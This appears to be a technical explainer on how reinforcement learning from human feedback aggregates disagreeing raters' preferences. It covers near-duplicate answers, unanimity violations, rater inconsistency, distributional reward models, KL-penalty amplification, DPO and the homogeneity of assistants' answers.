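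Suppose two raters together choose a warm answer over a blunt one 60% of the time. If each rater chooses it 60% of the time, each values it 0.41 points more than the blunt one. But one rater might almost always choose it and value it 10 points more, while the other chooses it 20% of the time and values it 1.39 points less. The average difference is then 4.3 points, about ten times as large, even though the pooled records look the same. The logistic curve is almost flat at a difference of 10 points, so making the first rater's preference even stronger would hardly change the choices.

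Halpern and colleagues note that the average could be recovered if the chance of choosing an answer rose linearly with the difference in value. Developers can't count on people choosing that way, but they can collect other information. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people reported their values as numbers, fitting scores to those numbers by least squares would recover the average utility. This is a reason to use rating scales like the slider in the PRISM study, as long as one person's 70 means the same as another's.

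Another option is to ask each rater for more than one comparison and keep each rater's choices together. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the types of people in the population and their proportions. A developer could then optimise for average utility or for a more egalitarian goal. It can also help to ask raters to pick the best of three answers, or to record how long they take to decide, since response times contain information about how strongly people feel.

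### Near-duplicate answers

B beat A in the three-answer example only because C was included. Without C, A would win by 55 to 45. Every rater ranked C directly below B, so C could be a slightly worse copy of B, with a clumsy sentence added. Because every rater prefers B to this copy, adding it raises B's Borda score from 0.45 to 0.725, even though no rater has changed their mind about A or B.

That reversal requires every rater to notice the clumsy sentence. If they couldn't tell B and C apart and picked between them at random, A would keep its lead by 0.55 to 0.475. But copies that nobody can tell apart can still lower the score of the answer they copy. Suppose C is again a distinct and worse answer, and the language model has also produced eight rewordings of B. Each version of B is now compared mostly with other versions of B, which it beats only half the time, so its Borda score falls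 to 0.545, just below A's 0.55.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that under the standard fit, adding an answer almost identical to an existing one can noticeably change the scores, however close the two are. They illustrate the problem with the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of rater, who gave different weight to food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original answers scored descriptions about romance highest on average. After training on a dataset with extra near-copies, descriptions about art scored highest.

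As a remedy, they propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others in the dataset. They represent each answer by an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its meaning and locates it as a point in space. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer, so near-copies split a single region. In one illustration, an answer has a weight of 0.375. After they add a close copy, the two have weights of 0.025 and 0.395, and the other weights barely change. With this weighting, the average scores for food, art and romance stayed roughly the same when the researchers added the copies.

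The Paris study used one prompt and simulated raters, and Procaccia and colleagues say that it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice. Their theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, while in real datasets an answer may appear only once. The weights also depend on the embedding, and Halpern and colleagues observe that the developer must now decide what counts as similar instead of finding duplicates. Still, Zhang and colleagues found little variety among candidates written by a single model, so near-copies are likely to be common in such sets.

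### Overruling everyone

The Borda theorem assumes that each answer can have any score. A reward model with that freedom never contradicts a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers a to b, then anyone who prefers b to some third answer also prefers a to it, so a must have the higher Borda score. But a real reward model has to score answers no rater has seen. It calculates these scores from features the answers share, so changing the score of one answer changes the scores of others.

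Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a single reward model fitted to people who disagree can break unanimity by scoring an answer that everyone prefers below the alternative. Their proof covers linear reward models, which score each answer with a weighted sum of a fixed list of features, much like the last layer of a typical reward model with the rest of the network frozen. The result holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of similar losses.

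Their counterexample has six answers and two groups of raters. To make it easier to follow, we can suppose that the features are detail and warmth, and that three of the answers are as follows.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 3 | 2 | 0.81 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 0.54 |
| Short | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |

Suppose 60% of the raters like detail and warmth equally, so they rank the long answer first, the medium one second and the short one last. The other 40% want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth, so they rank the answers in the opposite order. The raters split 60–40 on every pair, and the loss is smallest when the three scores are evenly spaced. The answers are evenly spaced in detail, so the best fit gives detail a weight of about 0.27 and warmth a weight of zero.

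The other three answers are near-copies of these. The copy of the short answer has slightly less detail and a little more warmth. The 40% prefer it to the original because it is less detailed, and the 60% prefer it because the extra warmth outweighs the lost detail, but the reward model gives it a lower score because the score depends only on detail. This unanimous comparison pushes the weights in the right direction, but the two answers are so alike that it barely affects the total loss.

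Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to spending a limited budget. When raters disagree, larger weights increase the loss on every comparison that goes the other way, so training settles on weights of moderate size. A comparison has more influence on how that budget is divided if many others point in the same direction or if its two answers have very different features. The fitted model can therefore contradict a unanimous preference between two similar answers.

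*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) measures how often this happens with real preferences, using data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups of people discussing a topic. In each vote, five people ranked four statements. The researchers sampled 500 votes at a time and fitted a linear reward model to each sample with the Bradley–Terry loss. The models reversed 2.24% of the pairs on which all five people agreed and 22.71% of those on which only a majority did.

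Their own fitting method, which penalises reversals more directly, reduced these figures to 0.44% and 1.72% using the same features. Most of the reversals therefore came from the choice of loss rather than from features too crude to express the preferences. But the researchers measured reversals on the comparisons used for fitting, so the results don't show which method would do better on new statements. Nasipuri and colleagues also found a wrong value in Ge and colleagues' proof, but correcting it doesn't change the theorem.

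Developers usually train much more than the last layer, which makes the reward model more flexible, but Hollender and Kraiczy show that some added flexibility isn't enough to avoid the problem. Unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and limits on the size of its weights. However, they build each counterexample for a model of a given size, and the polynomial counterexamples need more answers as the degree rises. Their results don't show that large reward models often violate unanimity.

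A large group of raters will rarely be unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that failing to follow a unanimous preference matters more when answers are ranked by a few written principles, as in constitutional AI, because the same answer can easily rank higher under all of them. The reward model could then give the higher reward to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another.

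They also prove that, for linear reward models and under suitable assumptions, unanimity holds if the differences between the compared answers are all the same size and spread evenly in all directions. Real comparisons are unlikely to be so balanced when most candidate answers are similar, but developers could get closer by choosing or reweighting the pairs. Even perfectly balanced data would not guarantee that the scores follow the majority when opinion is split.

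## Telling disagreement from noise before training

A reward model treats every recorded choice as a preference. But of the 40 raters who chose the blunt answer for the panicking speaker, some may like blunt advice, and others may have taken "helpful" to mean practical. A few may have clicked without reading, or had no opinion and answered only because the task required it. A developer should handle these cases differently but can't tell them apart from the recorded choices alone.

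| Why the rater chose the blunt answer | What would reveal it | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| They like blunt advice | They choose it again, and choose similar answers elsewhere | Keep the choice and decide how to serve both groups |
| They read "helpful" as "practical" | They are consistent, but explain the criterion differently from other raters | Reword the question and ask again |
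| They weren't paying attention | They also miss obvious failures | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| They have no opinion | Their choice changes when the question comes round again | Exclude the choice or give it little weight |

A developer who mistakes careless labels for real differences in preference will train on noise, but filtering out real differences as if they were errors will delete a minority's views.

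### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should find out whether judgments are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. People with no view may still answer, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

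They sort raters' responses into four categories:

- A *non-attitude* comes from someone who has no preference. It carries no information about values, so the developer should exclude it or give it little weight.
- A *constructed preference* is one that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. It carries weak information, and the remedy is to ask the question better.
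- A *measurement artefact* comes from a fault in the task or a misunderstanding of it. An example is a high score for an answer that only repeats the prompt.
- A *genuine preference* reflects the rater's values or tastes, even if these aren't fully settled. Methods that represent disagreement are meant for this category.

To tell the categories apart, they propose four consistency tests. A developer can show a rater the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, or swap the order of the two answers. The score on each of these three tests is the share of items on which the rater's two responses match. On a 100-point scale, responses within about 15 points count as a match. The fourth test checks whether a rater takes a similar position on different items that involve the same value.

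None of these tests detects differences in how raters interpret "helpful", because a rater who always takes the word to mean "informative" will be consistent. To find such differences, a developer has to interview raters or compare statistically how different groups respond to the same items.

### Inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms

Few preference datasets show the same item to the same person twice. PRISM, in which people rated answers from many models on a slider, contains some repeats by accident. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of near-identical items that one person had rated, and in 136 of these (20%) the two scores differed by at least 15 points. This figure overstates the inconsistency, because the two answers were not identical in about half of those pairs. Only 44 pairs had the same prompt, answer and model. One rater saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?"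 to the message "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs. That figure appears to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, with an overall inconsistency rate of 55%. Many of these pairs are probably different answers to the same opening message, which raters had good reason to score differently.

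They classified the 44 exact repeats by hand, judging 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artefacts and one a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the constructed preferences, a rater scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 the other time. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind.

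The researchers examined only 44 cases, which they selected because the scores differed, so the proportions can't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole. The classification also relied on their judgment of whether anyone could have a stable preference about the content. They counted all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, but PRISM showed several answers side by side, and a plain greeting may have looked worse next to a livelier one.

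The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. The prompts range from harmless to clearly dangerous, and most are borderline. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs that made similar requests in different words. They found seven and judged three of them equivalent. On these three, 71% of raters' paired scores were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other version.

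In the remaining four pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other, and 8% of paired scores put them in the wrong order by more than 15 points. The overall inconsistency rate for PluriHarms, 35.7%, counts any gap of at least 15 points in all seven pairs, including gaps in the right direction. The three equivalent pairs are a better guide to inconsistency, although a single researcher decided that they were equivalent and the raters may not have agreed. On average, raters scored one reactor prompt 15 points higher than the other, perhaps because it mentioned ignoring alarms.

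### Whether removing inconsistent raters changes the verdict

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. For this analysis, they measured inconsistency for each rater on each theme, such as self-harm, by dividing the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected in random groups of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary about as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. They then repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote, counting each score above 50 as a vote for "harmful".

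Seventeen verdicts flipped when only the more consistent half of raters voted instead of all raters, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half voted. The total is 28 of 150 prompts, or 18.7%, so the reported figure seems to combine the two comparisons. If so, removing the less consistent raters would flip about 11% of verdicts.

The more consistent half of raters also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the pooled ratings toward permissiveness. But PluriHarms deliberately includes both mild and serious prompts, so a careful rater should give different scores within a theme. Someone who calls everything about self-harm dangerous gets a lower ratio than someone who separates a question about prevention from a request for methods. Removing people with high ratios could therefore remove a minority who sincerely hold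 permissive views.

Li and colleagues interpret disagreement in the same data as a difference in values. Raters who had experienced more toxicity online tended to see more harm, and more educated raters saw less. Such traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Ghafouri and colleagues found that traits barely predicted how inconsistent a rater was. Both findings can be true, since a person's background may slightly shift how much harm they see without affecting how consistently they judge it.

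### Objections to the diagnosis

Developers could try to account for inconsistency with a richer noise model, such as one that estimates each rater's reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this works for some constructed preferences. If someone chooses one answer in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference for it, and training on that preference is reasonable. But they argue that a noise model would treat a rater who has no preference the same as one who reacts to the wording, although the two need different remedies. They also argue that ordinary noise models can't handle inconsistency that leans in one direction, but their evidence for this depends on the questionable ratio described above.

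Inattention is a simpler explanation for the erratic scores, but it probably doesn't account for all of them. The researchers report that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with the wording and the type of content. It's still unclear whether the person who scored a greeting at 10 and later at 100 had no opinion or was rushing. The difference hardly matters for training, because both scores are weak evidence of what that person wants.

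They concede that nobody has yet shown that filtering or reweighting by consistency produces a better reward model. They also do not establish how common these problems are in other training data.

### How often raters disagree, and why

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters who scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as contested if raters favoured different answers, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. The original release of HelpSteer2 excluded the examples with high disagreement.

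Three of the researchers then read 50 contested pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. The most common causes were:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
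| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

In MultiPref, another 20% of contested pairs set one way of refusing a request against another.

These causes call for different remedies. People who disagree about whether advice on a necklace should take 53 words or 356 have different tastes, and neither side is wrong. Other disagreements come from ambiguous requests. When one prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one answer described itself as robust and scalable, while the other imitated the server's command line. Here the assistant could ask what the user meant. When raters disagree because some missed an error, the developer needs someone to check the facts.

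Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. That is plausible for disagreements about length and format, but they inferred the causes of disagreement from the text of the answers and didn't test whether raters would make the same choice again.

They also found that scores from standard reward models don't show which pairs are contested. Models trained on either dataset gave contested pairs score gaps about as wide as those for pairs on which raters agreed, although a split vote should narrow the gap. This happened even when training used every rater's judgment instead of the majority's. When the researchers tested whether a narrow gap could identify contested pairs, the standard models they trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A likely reason is that a reward model scores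 new pairs using general patterns. If long answers usually win, it will give a long answer a higher score whether or not people disagree about that one.

An AI judge also failed to register when people disagreed. It named a winner in 74% of contested MultiPref pairs and 73% of pairs on which people agreed. When raters were split over whether to comply with a request or refuse it, the judge usually chose the answer that complied.

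### Predicting a spread of scores

*Distributional preference learning*, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose for detecting hidden context, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. In the simpler version, the model predicts a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and treats the scores as normally distributed. When a rater prefers answer a to answer b, the loss is

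−log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the expression in brackets into the predicted probability that a wins.

Suppose the mean score of the warm answer is one point higher than that of the blunt one. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of raters will choose the warm answer. The loss is 0.08 for each rater who does and 2.54 for each who doesn't. If both standard deviations are 2, the prediction falls to 64%, and the losses are 0.45 and 1.02. A wide spread therefore raises the loss when raters agree but lowers it by more when they are split. A split vote on one pair could mean either that the means are close together or that the spreads are wide. The model needs comparisons with many other answers to tell which.

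A second version divides the scale into evenly spaced values and predicts a probability for each, so the scores need not follow a bell curve. In both versions, the spread is meant to represent hidden context and would remain even with unlimited data.

To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues define

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[σ(a)²])

The variance and the average, E, are taken over all answers a. If the mean scores have a variance of 4 and the average variance within an answer is 1, r² is 0.8. By the model's estimate, 80% of the variation in scores then comes from differences between answers and 20% from hidden context.

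On Anthropic's public dataset, which has separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, the simpler version of the measure gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The second version gave 0.63 for helpfulness, 0.53 for harmlessness and 0.41 for the combined data. Neither model was given any indication that the combined data used two standards, so the drop is good evidence that r² responds to hidden context. But the values differ so much between versions that a developer should use the same version when comparing datasets.

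A low r² doesn't identify the cause, since careless raters and raters with different values can both lower it.

Detecting individual contested pairs is harder than detecting a mixed dataset. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a model with the simpler version's loss, it scored 0.55 and 0.57 in their two datasets, little better than chance. It was also much worse than a standard reward model at predicting which answer raters preferred. They got better results by training on ties and on the difference between slight and strong preferences, but their best model reached only 0.65, which is still a weak basis for decisions about single answers.

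Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the spread to score answers more cautiously, giving each one a score near the bottom of its predicted range. They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of cases, compared with 13% for the model with cautious scoring. The cautious model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the standard model. But cautious scoring would also penalize any answer that divides people, such as a religious reply that some grieving users would want.

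### Finding the features that divide raters

A wide spread shows that the model's input is missing something, but it doesn't identify what. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find readable features that predict raters' choices without guessing those features in advance.

The method converts each answer into an embedding and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each input with a few active features, then learns 32 recurring differences, about four of which apply to a typical pair. A language model reads examples of each difference and describes it, for example as "uses emojis". Finally, a regression estimates how much each difference changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

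Across seven datasets, these features achieved on average 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance. They also matched raters' own explanations more often than unrelated features did (60% versus 33%).

Preferences varied between datasets. Jokes helped an answer on Reddit and on LMArena, a website where visitors compare models, but hurt it in Anthropic's data. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often because voters chose a toxic alternative. If a developer mixes these datasets without recording the source of each comparison, the source becomes hidden context.

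Movva and colleagues looked for features that divide people within Community Alignment, a dataset that links choices to individual raters. They gave each rater their own weight for a feature and measured how widely the weights varied. The most divisive feature was whether an answer used paragraphs or bulleted lists, with a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next feature. Most people strongly favoured lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

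This difference appears to reflect real taste. The researchers used up to 16 of each rater's conversations to estimate that person's weight for paragraphs, which improved predictions of the same person's choices in other conversations. The gain was small, at most about 1%, but random clicking wouldn't have produced it.

The descriptions need checking against examples. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 34 percentage points, although three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model trained on this data could still learn to penalise answers for emphasising sustainability when it is relevant.

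### The order of the checks

Before paying for any ratings, a developer can run the first steps of Movva and colleagues' method, which need only the candidate answers, to see which differences the raters will be able to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend replacing broad terms such as "helpful" with specific questions and letting raters say they are unsure.

During collection, the developer should record who made each judgment, have several people judge some of the same pairs, and vary the order of the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also recommend 15–20 repeats per rater, but few datasets have enough judgments per rater for that. HelpSteer2's raters judged about 75 pairs each, so repeating 5% would give about four repeats per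 rater, enough to estimate the consistency of the whole pool but not of one person.

Once the ratings are in, the developer should check raters' consistency first, because the later methods can't distinguish an unstable answer from a minority view. The developer should read the flagged cases before excluding anyone. Interviews with 10–20 raters can then show whether consistent raters who disagree understood the question the same way. If they didn't, the developer should reword it and collect those judgments again.

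With the remaining data, the developer can both look for features that divide raters and fit a distributional model. To test whether a suspected piece of context matters, such as the instructions a rater followed, the developer can add it to the model's input. If r² rises, that context contributed to the disagreement. Otherwise, the next step is to read the answers with the widest spreads.

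## Optimising the assistant against the averaged score

Developers train the assistant to score highly on the fitted reward model. If one answer scores modestly higher than the alternatives, this training can lead the assistant to give that answer to almost every user. The strength of this effect depends mainly on λ, the weight of the KL penalty.

### The objective and its solution

For each prompt x, training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

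E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over answers y drawn from the policy, r is the reward model's score, and π_ref is the reference model. The penalty is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

with the sum running over all possible answers. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) still gives this as the standard objective. Papers differ in their notation: many write β for λ, and some write β for its inverse.

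The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy, π*, multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. We can see why by rewriting the objective as λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π*.

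For any two answers a and b, Z(x) cancels out:

π*(a) / π*(b) = (π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / λ)

Halving λ therefore has the same effect as doubling every score. The formula describes the target of training. A real assistant may not reach it, because one network has to handle every prompt and developers can stop training early.

### From an 80–20 split to near-uniform behaviour

In the college-grant example, 80% of students chose the answer that left out the grant, so its fitted score is log 4 higher. Suppose the reference model gives each answer half the time. After training, the odds in favour of the majority's answer are exp(log 4 / λ), or 4^(1/λ), to 1. The table shows the result and how much each group of students values what it receives.

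| λ | Share of answers without the grant | Utility, higher-income students | Utility, lower-income students | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | over 99.999% | 0.60 | almost 0 | 0.48 |

At λ = 1 the policy reproduces the students' 80–20 split. At λ = 0.1 the odds against mentioning the grant are 4^10, or about a million to one, so the assistant effectively never mentions it, even though the reward model recorded the split correctly. The same λ also amplifies narrower splits, turning the 60–40 vote for the warm answer to the panicking speaker into 98%.

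How often the reference model gives each answer matters most when λ is large. If it left out the grant 10% of the time, training would raise that share to 31% at λ = 1, but to over 99.999% at λ = 0.1. If it left out the grant only once in a million answers, the share would reach just 51% at λ = 0.1. An answer that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero for any positive λ.

Amplification helps when the minority is mistaken, since a policy that copied an 80–20 split on a factual question would be wrong a fifth of the time. Copying the split also does little for a minority with different needs. At λ = 1, a lower-income student has a one-in-five chance of hearing about the grant, and so does a student who has no use for it. A policy's average utility is a weighted average of the utilities of its answers, so no mixture of answers can have a higher average utility than the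 best single answer.

Training amplifies a wrong ranking as readily as a right one. In the grant example, the scores put the answers in the wrong order, so stronger optimisation lowers average utility from 0.54 to 0.48. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that seemingly minor errors in the reward model can become large in the policy.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, called the extreme case *preference collapse*. In their simplest example, raters split 51–49, and without any penalty the best policy always gives the answer that 51% prefer. With a penalty, the policy favours that answer more as the penalty weakens. If the model starts by giving each answer half the time, the formula gives the majority's answer 60% of the time at λ = 0.1 and 98% at λ = 0.01.

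Xiao and colleagues showed that such bias remains even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Earlier researchers had often blamed it on reward models that were too simple or had too little data. The bias comes from the KL penalty, which pulls the policy toward the reference model, including tendencies that no rater approved. Replacing KL with a related measure of distance doesn't remove the bias. Stopping training early limits it but doesn't change the policy that training is moving toward.

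They proposed replacing the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. With this bonus, the best policy gives each answer with probability proportional to exp(r), so the grant example produces an 80–20 mix regardless of the reference model. They trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, with the standard penalty and with a variant of the bonus adapted to natural language. They measured how far each policy was from the proportions implied by the reward model, again using KL divergence. For Llama, the distance was 2.23 with the standard penalty and 1.57 with the bonus. For OPT, it was 1.16 with the penalty and 0.68 with the bonus.

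This is direct evidence that the form of the penalty affects how closely an assistant follows the split in its reward model. It doesn't show that people prefer the result, because the reward model was the measure.

### Direct preference optimisation

Developers who skip the reward model don't avoid any of this. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs the exponential solution backwards, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Solving the formula for the reward gives

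r(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + λ log Z(x)

Every policy therefore implies a set of rewards for which it would be the best policy. The last term is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

L(π) = Σ log(1 + exp(−λ [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x))]))

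As before, y⁺ is the answer the rater preferred and y⁻ the one they rejected. A developer can compute everything in this formula from the records and the two models. Compared with the reference model, training raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, and it needs no newly generated answers.

Apart from the substitution, this is the same loss on the same records. With the 80–20 grant data, the loss is smallest when the implied reward gap is log 4, which again gives odds of 4^(1/λ) to 1 when starting from even odds. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that the two methods give the same policy when raters disagree, provided λ is the same and the policy can give each answer any probability. DPO still averages people's preferences, but it leaves developers no separate reward model to inspect.

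Real networks don't have that freedom, so the methods can give different results. Xiao and colleagues cite studies in which DPO did worse than training with a reward model. One possible reason is that DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, while reinforcement learning scores new answers as the policy changes.

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes another weakness. The DPO loss depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not on which answer is now more likely. If the reference model gave the rejected answer 100 times as often as the preferred one, and training cuts this to 10 times, the loss falls and the training signal weakens, even though the assistant still gives the rejected answer far more often.

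### How alike assistants' answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) examines how varied assistants' answers are in practice. The researchers collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that allow a lot of randomness. The researchers then turned the answers into embeddings and measured their similarity on a scale where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

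In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe some iPhone cases. Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

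Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much this shows. Jiang and colleagues compared their figures with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible answers to one request will be closer than that, because they share a topic and a format. A fairer comparison is with pairs of answers to one request that express different ideas, such as one that calls time a river and another that calls it a thief. Depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues identified such pairs, 20% or 32% of them scored above 0.8. The corresponding figure in the original study was 61%, from a test with a setting meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remains.

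The models still don't look diverse in the reanalysis. Across the 43 models whose answers Jiang and colleagues shared, 90% of the metaphors for time involved a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but didn't use it because they suspected that most of the submissions were AI-written.

They also found that asking 15 newer models for startling imagery, or telling them to avoid the obvious choice, reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. Users can ask for an unusual metaphor, but a student can't ask the assistant to mention the Pell Grant without having heard of it.

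### How much preference training explains

Preference training can reduce variety, as the formula shows, and Halpern and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning did so. But the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured may have other causes. They tested finished models without comparing each one to its version from before preference training, and they say the causes remain unclear. The models may have learned from the same web pages or from one another's output, which would explain identical phrases better than raters' shared liking for those phrases.

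Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compare each of 500 pairs. Scores from reward models and AI judges tracked the average human rating less closely when raters disagreed or when answers were of similar quality. The second result is partly to be expected, since similar answers differ less. But if a reward model gives different scores to two answers that people like equally, training will favour one of them for no good reason. At λ = 0.1, a gap of 0.5 between the scores is enough to make the assistant produce one answer 148 times as often as the other.

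To separate the causes, researchers would have to give the same prompts to one model before and after preference training, then repeat the training with different values of λ.

### Whether users are served well on average

Losing variety might be acceptable if the remaining answers served people well on average. Gölz and colleagues measure this with *distortion*, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained policy's average utility. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means users could be getting a third of what was possible. In the grant example, the best answer has an average utility of 0.60 and the trained policy has 0.48, so the ratio is 1.25.

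In Gölz and colleagues' model, each user values every answer between 0 and 1. Users choose between pairs of answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula with choice sharpness β. As an illustration, they suggest β ≈ 4.6, at which a user picks a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time. They assume the developer has unlimited comparisons made by a random sample of users.

Some loss is unavoidable even then. Suppose 19% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 81% value the special answer at 0 and the rest at 0.1. At β = 4.6, the special answer wins half its comparisons with every other answer, and the others also tie among themselves. The data look like coin flips, although the special answer has an average utility of 0.19 and each of the others only 0.08. When each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

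(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is 2.34 at β = 4.6. Nash learning, a method that trains directly on win rates, achieves this limit. RLHF without a KL penalty does worse, but its distortion is at most the square of this figure, or about 5.5.

### How the loss can become exponential

Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in β when there is a limit on how far the policy may move. A simplified version of their example, again with β = 4.6, uses three answers to the panicking speaker: a detailed rehearsal plan, a few generic tips and a comic poem.

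| Answer | Value to 96% of users | Value to 4% of users | Average utility | Chosen over the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | – |
| Tips | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 4.4% |
| Poem | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |

The plan is clearly best, and most users would rather have the tips than the poem. But suppose the plan appears in the comparison data a hundred times as often as either of the others. The scores of the tips and the poem then depend almost entirely on how often users choose each over the plan. The 96% nearly always choose the plan, so their mild preference for the tips over the poem barely affects the scores. The 4% choose the poem over the plan almost every time, so the poem scores higher than the tips.

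That wouldn't matter if the assistant could give the plan, which has the highest score. But suppose the reference model writes such plans so rarely that the assistant can't learn to give them within the KL limit, and otherwise gives tips and poems equally often. Training then moves the assistant toward the poem, and average utility falls to 0.04. Giving the tips would have achieved 0.19.

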